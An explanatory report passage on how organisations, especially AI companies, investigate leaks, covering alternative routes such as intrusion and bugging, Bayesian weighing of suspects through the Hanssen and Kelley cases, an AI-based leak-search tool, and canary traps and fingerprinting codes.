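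The lab can also change its routine for later plans. If it stops telling the reseller about price changes until the day they happen, and the rival no longer seems to anticipate them, that points to the reseller, since an inside leaker would have kept leaking. One such result isn't conclusive, because a leaker may have heard about the investigation and gone quiet for a while.

### Intrusion

*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024) reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and took details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The article is a reprint of a New York Times report based on two people familiar with the incident. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Anyone who repeated what was on the forum would have sounded the same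 as someone who had heard it from an employee.

OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and, as far as they knew, was a private individual who wasn't working for a foreign government. The public didn't find out until 2024, so for more than a year an investor who suspected an OpenAI employee of talking wouldn't have known that there was another possible explanation. Even inside a company, the people looking for a leaker may not know about a break-in, so they should ask whether there has been one.

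An intruder knows what was on the system they broke into. If a rival seems to know what engineers wrote on a forum, including old and trivial threads, but nothing the same engineers said in meetings that week, an intrusion becomes more likely, because an employee chatting to a friend would probably mention both. Login records may also help, for instance if they show that one account read hundreds of threads in a night from an unfamiliar address. But an intruder who has stolen an employee's password will appear in those records under the employee's name, so an investigator who assumes the employee was using the account may accuse the victim.

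### Accidental publication

Nolan reported that the files Anthropic exposed in March 2026 didn't require a password and that several had ordinary web addresses. A default setting caused the exposure. Staff had uploaded drafts as they always did, so a review of their behaviour would have found nothing odd. Anthropic secured the files only after Fortune told the company about them.

Nolan also describes two similar mistakes at Apple. In 2018 a publicly accessible index of Apple's website listed the names of new iPhones hours before the launch. In late 2025 Apple released a redesigned App Store site without disabling its debugging files, which let anyone with a browser read the site's code.

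An investigator can easily check whether a document is exposed now by trying to fetch it from a computer outside the company without logging in. Checking whether it was exposed in the past is harder, because a store that is closed today may have been open earlier. That requires old configuration records, request logs or copies in web archives. Nolan adds that AI coding tools have made exposed files much easier to find, since they can crawl a site and spot patterns in file names that a person might miss. Accidental exposure is therefore a more likely explanation for a rival's knowledge than it used to be.

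The exposed store also cannot explain everything an outsider might know. Anthropic said that the files were early drafts of material for publication and did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or security architecture. If that is right, an outsider who knew how the new model worked must have learned it some other way.

### Access that outlasts the job

Companies usually close the accounts of people who resign, but those people may still be able to open files that colleagues once shared with them. The Information reported in 2026 that this had happened at Apple. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple's lawyers had sent some of them stern letters saying they had confidential Apple material. People familiar with the matter said that many had it because of an Apple policy, not because they had tried to steal anything. Apple had removed departing employees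 from most of its corporate systems, but they could still open files that others had shared with them while they worked there.

Apple (2026) alleges in a lawsuit that former employees now at OpenAI engaged in a pattern of trade-secret theft. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". Having access to a file, opening it and using it at work are three different things.

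A former employee who still has access is easy to overlook, because they aren't on the list of current staff, and a list of closed accounts suggests they can no longer get in. The investigator has to start from the file and check who can open it today. Comparing versions of the plan also helps. Suppose a product manager left the lab for the rival on 20 January. From memory, she could have told her new colleagues about the 10 January version, which set a 30 per cent cut from 15 March. But the rival's offer matched the 24 January version, which set a 40 per cent cut from 1 March. So if she was the source, she either still had access to the file or had a friend at the lab who kept her up to date. The file's access log might show which.

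### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked at the company as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty.

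OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the device and where it had come from, and identified an employee who had planted it a few days earlier. Its statement, quoted in Quinn's *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*, doesn't explain what the models contributed. OpenAI also said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

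The evidence in the criminal complaint is more conventional. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room eight times in September, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* (2026). After finding the recorder, the company put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it allegedly filmed him coming in and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff found a bag he had left unattended, containing a similar recorder, his wallet and his identity card.

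Prosecutors also allege that he used a workplace AI tool to ask about meeting rooms and their schedules, and that someone used a chatbot account associated with his spouse to ask how to build and hide a recorder. Some of those questions mentioned the unique hardware address of the device OpenAI found, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. If so, the address links the account to the device much more closely than corridor cameras could link an employee to it, though the account was not in his name.

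Alfozan had no authority to take part in the meetings in that room, so this report counts him as an outsider to what people said there. Most security teams would call this an insider case, because he was an employee who could walk into the building. But he would have been missing from the access set for any secret discussed in the room. An investigator who listed everyone at a meeting and then searched their messages and file downloads would have searched only innocent people and found nothing.

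Searching the accused employee's own messages and file logs might not have helped either. Someone can use a recorder and collect it later without opening company files or emailing anyone. The alleged questions about meeting rooms were asked inside OpenAI, but many employees ask where a meeting is. The alleged questions about building a recorder were in a family member's account.

An outsider who acts on such recordings would probably know about several unrelated projects that executives discussed in the room, perhaps including remarks that nobody wrote down, but little about the documents behind them. That pattern should prompt a physical search. According to Tom's Guide, a security sweep uncovered the recorder at OpenAI. There is no public evidence that any rival or government acted on what it picked up.

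It is also unclear how much information leaked. According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026), prosecutors said in November that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations throughout September, and that he had uploaded some to Dropbox. If that is right, the recording began weeks before anyone installed the device behind the television, so the installation date doesn't show when the leaks started.

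Prosecutors also alleged that Alfozan had frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. Some of the other evidence against him looks weak. Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that when prosecutors pointed to electronic devices in his home, his lawyers replied that the family used them to monitor heat, water and the cat's litter box.

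By late November the government had said it knew of nothing to show that Alfozan was a spy, a foreign agent or a thief of trade secrets. But at a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge, who had refused bail in October, ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at present, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan's lawyer said most or all of the government's concerns would prove illusory. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

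### Lucky guesses

Some outsiders are right because a lot of people are guessing, and people forward only the correct guesses to the security team. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people post predictions about an AI company's next release, and each has a 1-in-500 chance of getting the name, date and price right. On average, two of them will be right. If they guess independently, the chance that all 1,000 are wrong is (499/500)^1000, or about 13.5 per cent, so at least one is right about 86 per cent of the time. Two or more are right about 59 per cent of the time.

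How much a correct post proves therefore depends on how the team found it, even if the wording is identical. Suppose the prior probability of a leak is 2 per cent, and that anyone who had received the details would certainly post them. If the team had been watching one particular account since before the prediction, a correct post has a likelihood ratio of 500 and raises the probability that the account's owner knew to 91 per cent. If the team instead searched all 1,000 accounts for a match, it had an 86 per cent chance of finding one even without a leak. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.16, and the probability that somebody among the 1,000 knew rises from 2 to 2.3 per cent.

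People who post predictions also copy each other. If the 1,000 fall into 50 groups of 20, and everyone in a group repeats the same guess, the chance that anyone is right drops to about 10 per cent. But when a group is right, 20 people are right at once, which looks very much like a secret spreading. Before treating 20 matching posts as 20 pieces of evidence, the team should find out who posted first.

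The best way to check whether an account guessed a secret by luck is to see whether its next prediction is right. A lucky guesser has only a 1-in-500 chance of being right about the next equally difficult question, and because the team has chosen the account in advance this time, the other 999 accounts no longer matter. The team should also read the account's old predictions. If it has named 40 launch dates and got one right, it was probably right only because it guessed so often. A wrong second prediction doesn't completely rule out a leak, since a source may have talked only once.

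Cartmill was also one of many people guessing. Science fiction writers had been inventing superweapons for years, and the Manhattan Project's security officers had no reason to investigate stories whose weapons looked nothing like an atomic bomb.

### Ruling out one route

When the lab rules out an explanation, it has to divide that explanation's probability among all the remaining ones, in proportion to how likely they already were, rather than give it all to the leak. Suppose the lab assigns the probabilities in the middle column below to the explanations in the price-cut example, and then establishes from complete server logs that nobody outside could have fetched the plan from an unsecured store. The figures are invented. "Other routes" includes retained access, listening devices, suppliers, secrets that someone works out from a product's outputs, and AI tools that send data out.

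| Explanation for the rival's offer | Before the check | After ruling out accidental publication |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 34% | 37% |
| Intrusion | 10% | 11% |
| Accidental publication | 10% | 0% |
| Other routes | 13% | 15% |
| The plan never got out | 33% | 37% |

The probability of a leak rises by only about four percentage points before rounding, and the probability that the rival had its own reasons rises by nearly as much. If the logs were incomplete and would have caught an accidental publication only half the time, the probability of a leak would rise to just 35 per cent. To be much more confident that there was a leak, the lab needs evidence that would be common after a leak and rare otherwise, such as a phrase in the rival's contracts that otherwise appears only in a draft the lab sent to six people.

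## How likely it is that a given person leaked

If the lab finds a phrase in the rival's contracts that otherwise appears only in a draft the lab sent to six people, it will want to know how strongly to suspect each of them. *Data Leakage Detection* (Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina, 2011) proposes a formula for this. The paper considers a company that gives sensitive records to several partners and later finds some of those records somewhere they shouldn't be. In the paper, "agent" means a recipient of the records, not an AI agent.

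### The formula

The model allows only two explanations for how an item t got out. With probability p, called the guess probability, an outsider obtained it without help. Otherwise, one of the people in its access set V_t leaked it, and each of them is equally likely to have done so. The chance that a particular person in V_t leaked t is therefore (1 − p)/|V_t|, where |V_t| is the number of people in the set.

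The model also assumes that the source of one item has no bearing on the source of any other. The chance that someone leaked nothing is then the product of the chances that they didn't leak each item. A person counts as guilty if they leaked at least one:

P(i is guilty) = 1 − ∏ (1 − (1 − p)/|V_t|)

The product runs over the leaked items t that person i held.

Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina work through an example with three items and two recipients, A and B. Both have the first item, only A has the second, and only B has the third. All three turn up outside. If p is 0.2, the chance that A leaked the first item is 0.8/2, or 0.4, and the chance that A leaked the second is 0.8. The chance that A leaked neither is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, so the chance that A leaked at least one is 88 per cent. The same calculation gives 88 per cent for B.

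### If only one person leaked

Those two figures add up to 176 per cent, so they can't both be right if there was only one leaker. The formula allows for two leakers, and in this example that is by far the most likely explanation. The second item probably came from A and the third probably came from B, so the probability that both leaked is about 77 per cent. The probability that only A leaked is 11 per cent, and the probability that only B leaked is the same. The probability that neither leaked and the outsider guessed everything is just under 1 per cent.

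If the investigator knows that exactly one of the two people leaked, each has a 50 per cent probability of being the leaker, by symmetry. If at most one leaked, the probability is 48 per cent for each, and 3 per cent that neither did. The evidence is unchanged, so the drop from 88 per cent comes entirely from an assumption about how many people leaked, which an investigator may never have thought about.

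The formula is more misleading when the recipients held different numbers of the leaked items. Suppose that six items turn up outside, Ann held all six, Ben held three of them, and p is again 0.2. The formula gives Ann 99.8 per cent and Ben 78 per cent. But Ann could have leaked all six items herself. If Ben was the only leaker, the outsider must have guessed the other three, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.008. If at most one of them leaked, Ben's probability falls to less than 1 per cent, yet a manager who saw the formula's 78 per cent might well have suspended him.

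### Guess probability, overlap and number of holders

The table applies the formula to someone who held every item that turned up. In each row, the same number of people held each item.

| Leaked items | Holders of each | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 1 | 99.97% | 97% | 41% |
| 5 | 10 | 34% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 10 | 81% | 64% | 18% |

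The estimated probability that a person leaked rises with the number of leaked items they had. It falls as those items get easier to guess and as more people hold them. Fake records are useful partly because no outsider could find them independently, which brings p, the probability of guessing an item, close to zero.

The last row is implausible. If ten people held the same 20 items and p is 0.2, each of the ten is 81 per cent likely to be guilty, so the lab should expect about eight leakers. But the 20 items might be 20 lines of one memo. Someone who leaks a memo usually leaks all of it, so the lines probably came from one person. After the first line, the other 19 make a lucky guess less likely but add almost nothing about which of the ten leaked it. The independence assumption treats the lines as separate leaks, so each holder's probability of guilt rises with every line. Investigators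 can avoid most of this error by counting the memo as one item, although it is often unclear whether two facts in a news article came from the same document.

#### How rare leaks are

The formula doesn't include a prior probability. It uses p as the probability that the outsider guessed an item, given that the item has turned up. But if the lab estimates p by asking analysts to guess, as in the price-cut example, it instead gets the probability that an outsider would arrive at the item without help.

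Suppose one item has one holder, and there was a 2 per cent chance that she would leak it. The item was certain to turn up if she leaked it, and had a 20 per cent chance of turning up if she didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5, so if the item turns up, the odds that she leaked it rise from 2:98 to 10:98, a probability of about 9 per cent. The formula gives 80 per cent, which would be right only if she had a 44 per cent chance of leaking it to begin with.

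We can redo the three-item example with a prior and with related leaks. Assume that A and B each had a 2 per cent chance of being a leaker, independently of each other, and that a leaker passes on everything they have. These figures are invented, apart from the p of 0.2.

| Explanation | Prior × chance that all three items turn up | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neither leaked | 0.98² × 0.2³ = 0.0077 | 48% |
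| Only A leaked | 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.0039 | 25% |
| Only B leaked | 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.0039 | 25% |
| Both leaked | 0.02² = 0.0004 | 3% |

The probability that A is guilty falls from 88 per cent to 27. The lab would still be right to look into it, but the most likely single explanation is that neither of them did anything.

### Who is missing from the list

Every version of this calculation starts from a list of the people who knew. If one person supplied several items, that person must be on the list for each, so the investigator can look for people who are on every list. Perhaps 40 people at the lab knew the size of the price cut, 25 knew the date and 30 knew which customers it was for, but only four knew all three. The investigator can reasonably start with those four, who are the only suspects if there was a single source, the outsider guessed nothing and the lists are complete.

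The FBI's search for Robert Hanssen shows how incomplete the lists can be. Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, and he pleaded guilty. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes the search. In late 1986 the FBI learned that Moscow had arrested the Bureau's two most important Soviet sources, both KGB officers, and it set up a task force to find out whether someone in the Bureau had betrayed them. The task force couldn't work out who in the FBI had known about the two men, because document controls were poor and staff had ignored the need-to-know rule. It therefore investigated nobody, and in September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

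That was true but very weak evidence. A task force that couldn't list the suspects would have found no evidence whether or not the FBI had a spy, so its failure to find any had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Hanssen had in fact named both men to the KGB in October 1985, and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had already named them in June. The formula doesn't account for the same secret leaking from two agencies. Catching Hanssen or Ames would have seemed to explain the loss, but it wouldn't have cleared the other.

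Access records can also be wrong about people they do cover. Early in his career, while on a criminal squad in New York, Hanssen spent hours in an unmonitored file room reading about Soviet espionage cases unrelated to his work. A list of the staff assigned to those cases would have left him out. Later he ran thousands of searches on the FBI's computer system for secrets he had no need to know. He also searched for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. The system could record who had searched for what, but the FBI checked those records only after someone had made an allegation.

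#### Second-hand knowledge

Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina's model covers data that a company hands out, so the company knows who received what. People also pass on what they know in conversation. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, Hanssen habitually told FBI employees in other divisions, and staff at other agencies, about Soviet sources and investigations. Those listeners then knew secrets without appearing in any record of who had received them.

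At an AI company the equivalent might be an engineer who explains a training method to a colleague over lunch. If the colleague repeats it to a friend at a rival, the colleague is the one who told the rival, but only the engineer is in the access set. The engineer is also at fault if the colleague wasn't authorised to hear it. Adding a few imaginary "unlisted" people to the access set is crude, but it is better than assuming that the set includes everyone who knew.

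#### Unequal motives

The formula divides suspicion equally among the holders of an item, even if one of them has just accepted a job at the rival. This can leave out good evidence. By 1993 a joint CIA and FBI team had compelling evidence that Ames was spying for Moscow. Its final report presented him only as one of 40 CIA employees with access to the operations that had gone wrong, and included no comparable list for the FBI.

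But people are often bad at judging who has a motive. Hanssen's colleagues knew him as a devout Catholic with six children and strong anti-communist views. He didn't gamble, drink too much or spend ostentatiously. If the FBI had ranked its suspects by apparent motive, he would probably have come near the bottom. His motive was partly money, but the Bureau never asked him to fill in a financial disclosure form. Checkable facts, such as an unexplained payment, deserve much more weight than a colleague's impression that someone is disloyal.

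### A rare trait among 200 people

Investigators often narrow a long list by looking for a suspicious trait that few people share. Suppose 200 people knew a secret and one of them leaked it to a newspaper. The leaker is certain to have some trait, such as a personal friendship with a reporter there, that only 1 per cent of innocent people have. If the security team finds that one of the 200 has it, and nothing else sets her apart, the chance that she is the leaker is about one in three, because about two innocent people on the list would be expected to have it too. It would be a mistake to conclude from the 1 per cent figure that she is 99 per cent likely to be the leaker.

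About two of the 199 innocent people will have the trait, and so will the leaker, so each of these three people has about a one in three chance of being guilty. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since prior odds of 1 to 199 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 100 give posterior odds of 100 to 199. The mistake is to confuse the 1 per cent chance that an innocent person has the trait with the chance of about 67 per cent that a person with the trait is innocent.

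One-third is a high estimate because it rests on the assumption that the leaker always has the trait. If only half of the people who leak to a newspaper are friends with a reporter there, the probability drops to 20 per cent.

A second trait can help a lot. If the leaker is certain to have it, and it is as rare among innocent people as the first trait and unrelated to it, someone with both is 98 per cent likely to be guilty. But unrelated traits are hard to find. For example, someone who is friends with a reporter is also more likely to have her phone number and to have had dinner with her last month, so these facts are not independent evidence.

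As with the 1,000 predictions, a match is weaker evidence the more traits the team checks. If it checks 50 unrelated traits, each found in 1 per cent of innocent people, about 40 per cent of innocent people will have at least one, or nearly 80 of the 199. A team that starts with a suspect and reads through her messages until something looks odd has much the same problem, but nobody counts the traits it looked for and didn't find.

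### OpenAI's article-matching tool

Software can now do some of this work very quickly. In February 2026 The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relayed a report by The Information, based on one unnamed person, that OpenAI's security team uses a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the team gives the text to the tool, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool suggests possible sources by finding files and channels that contain the published information and showing who had access to them.

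Little else is known about the leak tool. The Decoder speculates that it may be related to an internal data agent that OpenAI's engineers had recently described. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) explains that this agent lets employees ask questions about company data in ordinary language and can draw on Slack, Google Docs and Notion. The paper presents it as a tool for business analysis and doesn't mention leaks. The agent can use only the data tables that the person asking already has permission to see. If the leak tool has the same design, the security team must have much wider permissions than an ordinary employee, because the tool reportedly searches other people's email.

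A tool like this could be good at finding documents that contained a leaked secret. For example, an article might give an internal codename and say that a model will launch with a limit of 40 messages a day. If the tool finds both details in one planning document dated a week earlier, the article is much less likely to be a lucky guess. Earlier versions of the document may also show when the leak happened, as with the price cut, which would help to clear anyone who had already lost access.

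The tool can't identify which of the people with access leaked the information. If the article's details were all in a Slack channel with 200 members, the tool only narrows the search to those members, which is where the previous example started. It would also miss anyone who heard the details at lunch, and any route that doesn't involve an employee's account, such as a recorder hidden behind a television.

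The written match may even be misleading. Suppose a reporter gets one fact from each of three people in different teams, and a manager happens to have put all three in a weekly summary. The summary matches the article best, so suspicion falls on its recipients, although none of the three sources received it. A search of written records will also tend to find people who write a lot down.

The base-rate problem gets worse as more people are searched. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's data platform has more than 3,500 internal users. Suppose a tool searched the messages of that many people, always flagged the leaker, and wrongly flagged only 1 in 500 of the others. It would still flag about seven innocent people for every article, so each person flagged would have a one-in-eight chance of being the source. This error rate is invented, as OpenAI hasn't published a real one. Xu and colleagues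 acknowledge that their agent can make mistakes, so it links to the underlying results for users to check. A leak tool should do the same, and investigators should read the original messages before speaking to anyone.

An email in which an employee sends the document to a reporter would be direct evidence, because it records the leak itself. But careful leakers don't use their work email. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with the tool. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the tool identified a leaker, and The Decoder's article appeared months before OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026.

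### The FBI's wrong suspect

After Ames was arrested in 1994, the FBI began looking for a second spy. It settled on Brian Kelley, an undercover CIA officer, and pursued him for years, but he was innocent and the spy was Hanssen.

Much of the case against Kelley came from an access list. He had uncovered evidence that led the FBI to investigate a State Department official for spying, but somebody warned the Russians and the case collapsed. In CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Kelley recalled that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the investigation, "and they eliminated everybody but me". He also seemed to know more than anyone else about several other cases that went wrong.

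Investigators can find a source by elimination only if the source is on their list of suspects. Each time they clear somebody, they should think it more likely that the source is someone not on the list, as well as becoming more suspicious of the people still on it. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that the source is one of seven people and suspect all seven equally, which gives each about a 13 per cent chance of being the source. If they then clear six beyond doubt, the chance that the seventh is the source rises to 56 per cent, and the chance that it is someone not on the list rises from 10 to 44 per cent. If they had been only 50 per cent sure of the list at the start, the seventh person would have a one in eight chance of being the source.

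The FBI itself was investigating the State Department official, so its staff also knew about the case. But the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its employees during the search, although it had information suggesting that the spy might be one of them. Thomas Kimmel, a senior agent, urged the Bureau to look at its own people in February 1999. He told CBS News that the reply was that the authorities were 99.9 per cent sure there was no spy in the FBI. For someone who really is that sure, even a clue 100 times more likely if the spy was in the FBI than if the spy was elsewhere would raise the probability only from 0.1 to 9 per cent.

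#### Tests that Kelley couldn't pass

The FBI searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and tested him with a series of stings. The first required him to take a polygraph, which he passed. In the next, an FBI agent posing as a Russian intelligence officer came to his door and offered to help him flee the country. Kelley reported the visit to a senior FBI official the next morning. His lawyer, John Moustakas, said the investigators took both results as signs of guilt, on the theory that only a perfect spy could beat a polygraph and see through the trick.

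If failing the polygraph would have counted against Kelley, passing it had to count in his favour, at least a little. Suppose, using invented rates, that an innocent officer passes 85 per cent of the time and reports the visitor 95 per cent of the time, while a spy passes 40 per cent of the time and reports the visitor 50 per cent of the time. If the two tests are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is about 0.25, and a suspicion of 56 per cent falls to 24 per cent. Now suppose instead that the suspect, if he is a spy, is a perfect one who is certain to do both. The likelihood ratio is then 1/(0.85 × 0.95), or about 1.24, and the suspicion rises from 56 to 61 per cent. Even on the investigators' theory, the results were barely evidence of guilt, and the investigators would also have had to consider how few spies are perfect.

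The investigators also found a hand-drawn map of a park where the FBI had seen Russian agents, and thought the marks on it showed where Kelley left documents. Kelley used the map for his runs in the park, which was a tenth of a mile from his home and even closer to Hanssen's.

In August 1999 FBI agents questioned Kelley for hours and tried to make him confess. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Brian Kelley dies at 68; veteran counterspy broke Russian code* (2011), he told them, "Your facts are wrong. Your conclusions are wrong. Your underlying hypothesis is wrong." The CIA suspended him on full pay, and he spent about 18 months at home expecting to be arrested. Moustakas said agents told Kelley's sisters, daughters, friends and colleagues that he was working for the Russian government.

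#### Why the investigators didn't change their minds

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, which refers to Kelley only as a CIA suspect, considered it understandable that the FBI picked him first, given what it knew. But it criticised the FBI for becoming convinced of his guilt when a long investigation had produced no conclusive evidence of spying. The FBI was convinced partly because he sometimes behaved in ways that looked suspicious, and partly because it believed an "objective and scientific process" had made him the lead suspect. A ranked list of suspects can convince investigators in the same way, even when it omits half the people who knew the information.

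About eight of the roughly 25 FBI investigators thought Kelley was telling the truth, according to CBS News. Several senior FBI managers also doubted that he was the right man, and expected the Justice Department to decline to prosecute. But the 70-page report the FBI sent to the department was written as if nobody had any doubt, and it left out important weaknesses in the evidence.

David Szady, who ran the investigation, rejected the criticism. He told CBS News that the information and the lost cases had pointed to the CIA, and that whenever his team looked at the FBI, something led them back to the CIA. The FBI later said this was because Hanssen had been steering suspicion towards the CIA. Szady conceded that Kelley "may have been wronged", but said that he wouldn't have done anything differently and that the investigation had caught the spy in the end.

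The FBI caught Hanssen because it tried to buy proof against Kelley. It spread word in Moscow that it would pay well for information, and obtained a Russian intelligence file with a recording of the spy talking to his handler. Someone who was in the room when the team played the recording told CBS News that the voice clearly wasn't Kelley's. Some of the team argued that Kelley was too clever to have made the call himself and must have used an intermediary. Then someone from the FBI recognised the voice as Hanssen's. The FBI later exonerated Kelley, and he went back to the CIA, where he taught other spy catchers about the mistakes in the case.

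## Planting false or differing information to find a leaker

An organisation can create new evidence about a leak by planting information and watching where it turns up. The investigators who suspected Brian Kelley instead mostly studied cases that had already gone wrong. In a canary trap, each recipient gets a slightly different version of the information, so the version that surfaces points to its recipient. A decoy is a false record, document or plan created so that any use of it reveals unauthorised knowledge.

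A decoy plan provides the same kind of evidence as the price cut that the lab dropped, but the lab designs the test. Because nobody will carry out the plan, the lab can choose its details at random, which makes a lucky guess very unlikely. Suppose it draws lots among 20 discounts, 100 start dates and 50 types of customer, giving 100,000 possible combinations. Any one offer from a rival that hasn't seen the plan then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching all three details, however good the rival is at forecasting. If the other numbers are the same as for the price cut (a 2 per cent prior and a 0.3 chance that an informed rival makes a matching offer), the likelihood ratio is 30,000. A matching offer would make it 99.8 per cent likely that the plan leaked, compared with 67 per cent for the real price cut.

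If the rival does nothing, the lab learns very little. The decoy must also be believable, so all 20 discounts should be ones the lab might really offer.

### Canary traps

If the lab shows the same decoy to 200 people, finding that decoy in a leak still leaves 200 suspects. A canary trap can narrow this down to one by giving each person a different version. The lab writes a memo and picks eight places where either of two wordings would do, such as "begin" or "start". Each place doubles the number of possible versions, so eight places give 2^8 = 256, enough for 200 people. In the guilt formula, each version then has an access set of one.

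In 2008 Tesla tried this with an email to its staff. Elon Musk said years later that the copies looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences, in a pattern that identified the leaker. Press accounts from that time describe a less successful Tesla canary trap, though they may be about a different email. In those accounts, the company's general counsel forwarded his own copy to the staff. This gave any leaker a safe version to pass on, because a leaked copy with his pattern no longer ruled out employees who had been sent a different one.

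A leaker can also defeat the trap without knowing about it. Extra spaces disappear when someone reads the email out over the phone, and "begin" may become "start" when a reporter paraphrases it. A summary may leave out most of the eight places. Each place that survives halves the list of suspects, so a newspaper quotation that includes three of them narrows 200 people to about 25. Differences in facts, such as a launch date of the 4th or the 11th, survive paraphrase much better, but they leave half the staff with the wrong date.

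A leaker's small edits can also point to the wrong person. The lab has given out 200 of its 256 versions, so if a leaker happens to change one of the eight places while tidying a sentence, there is about a 78 per cent chance that the result matches a colleague's version. With 20 places there would be over a million versions, and that chance would fall to about 1 in 5,000. The lab should therefore use more places than it needs to tell people apart, and treat a version it gave to nobody as a sign that someone has altered the text.

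### When recipients compare copies

Two people who compare their memos can see where the wording differs, typically in about four of the eight places. By choosing either wording in each of these places, they can make 16 versions. Two are their own, and about 11 of the other 14 are versions that colleagues received.

In *Collusion-Resilient Probabilistic Fingerprinting Scheme for Correlated Data* (2020), Yilmaz and Ayday describe how larger groups of colluding recipients commonly disguise a leaked copy, by using the value that most of their copies have in each place. The group also has to make some random changes, because the data's owner could otherwise combine the copies of every group of suspects in the same way and see which group produces the leaked copy. Yilmaz and Ayday consider changing data more dangerous than deleting it, because a changed copy may resemble an innocent recipient's.

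A fingerprinting code is a mathematical scheme for choosing which wording each person gets in each place, so that if colluders combine their copies, the owner can still identify at least one of them. The usual assumption is that colluders change only the places where their own copies differ, because they can't detect the other places where the wording varies.

If two people may have combined their copies, no code with two wordings per place can identify a guilty person with certainty. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each have a copy, and the leaked copy has the majority wording of the three in every place. Ann and Ben could have made it, because where their copies agree, that wording is the majority, and where they differ, they could have picked the one Cat has. The same is true of Ann and Cat, and of Ben and Cat. Nobody belongs to all three pairs, so the owner can't be sure that any one of them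 is guilty.

Dan Boneh and James Shaw proved that such codes always have some chance of error, as *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) recounts. They also showed that an owner who assigns the wordings at random and keeps the key secret can make that chance as small as they like. These codes therefore guarantee that the chance of accusing an innocent person stays below a limit chosen in advance. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* describes some codes that never accuse an innocent person, but one can handle only two colluders and another needs an impractically large number of alternatives in each place.

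#### How long the code has to be

*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) gives a fingerprint code whose length grows with c² log(n/ε), where c is the number of colluders, n the number of recipients and ε the permitted chance of error. Boneh and Shaw's codes were roughly the square of that length. *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* (Skoric and Oosterwijk, 2012) confirms that growth with c² is the best possible for large groups of colluders.

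The square comes from how scores accumulate. In Tardos's method, a person's score rises wherever their copy agrees with the leaked one and falls wherever it doesn't. Over m places, an innocent person's score typically ends up within about √m of zero. The colluders' combined score grows in proportion to m because the leaked copy was made from theirs. Divided among c colluders, that is roughly m/c each. A colluder stands out only if m/c is well above √m, so m must be well above c². The logarithm is needed to keep every innocent recipient from getting a high score by chance, which becomes harder as their number grows.

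Tardos's original construction has a constant of 100 and uses natural logarithms. For 200 people, two colluders and a 1 per cent chance of error, it needs

100 × 2² × ln(200/0.01) ≈ 4,000 places.

The code needs about 4,000 places where the wording can differ to trace two colluders, and about 100,000 to trace ten. Later papers shortened the code considerably, but even a code one-twentieth as long would need 200 places for two colluders. A one-page memo might have 20 places where a change of wording would go unnoticed, so it would have to grow to ten pages for the shorter code, or 200 pages for the original. A leaker could still remove most of the differences by paraphrasing the memo.

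A large data file can hold thousands of small changes, although Yilmaz and Ayday warn that long codes make the data less useful. The weights of a large AI model can also hold many changes, but training the stolen model further might erase them.

### Fake records

A company that shares a customer list with several partners can add different fake customers to each partner's copy. *AuditShare* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does this without requiring the partners to trust the company. In its example, a school shares pupils' records with several online education services. If the school knew which fake records each service had, it could leak one set itself and frame that service. The school instead offers the fake records in pairs of packages, and each service chooses one package from each pair. Cryptography hides these choices from the school, and a notary keeps a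 sealed record of them so that nobody can lie about them later.

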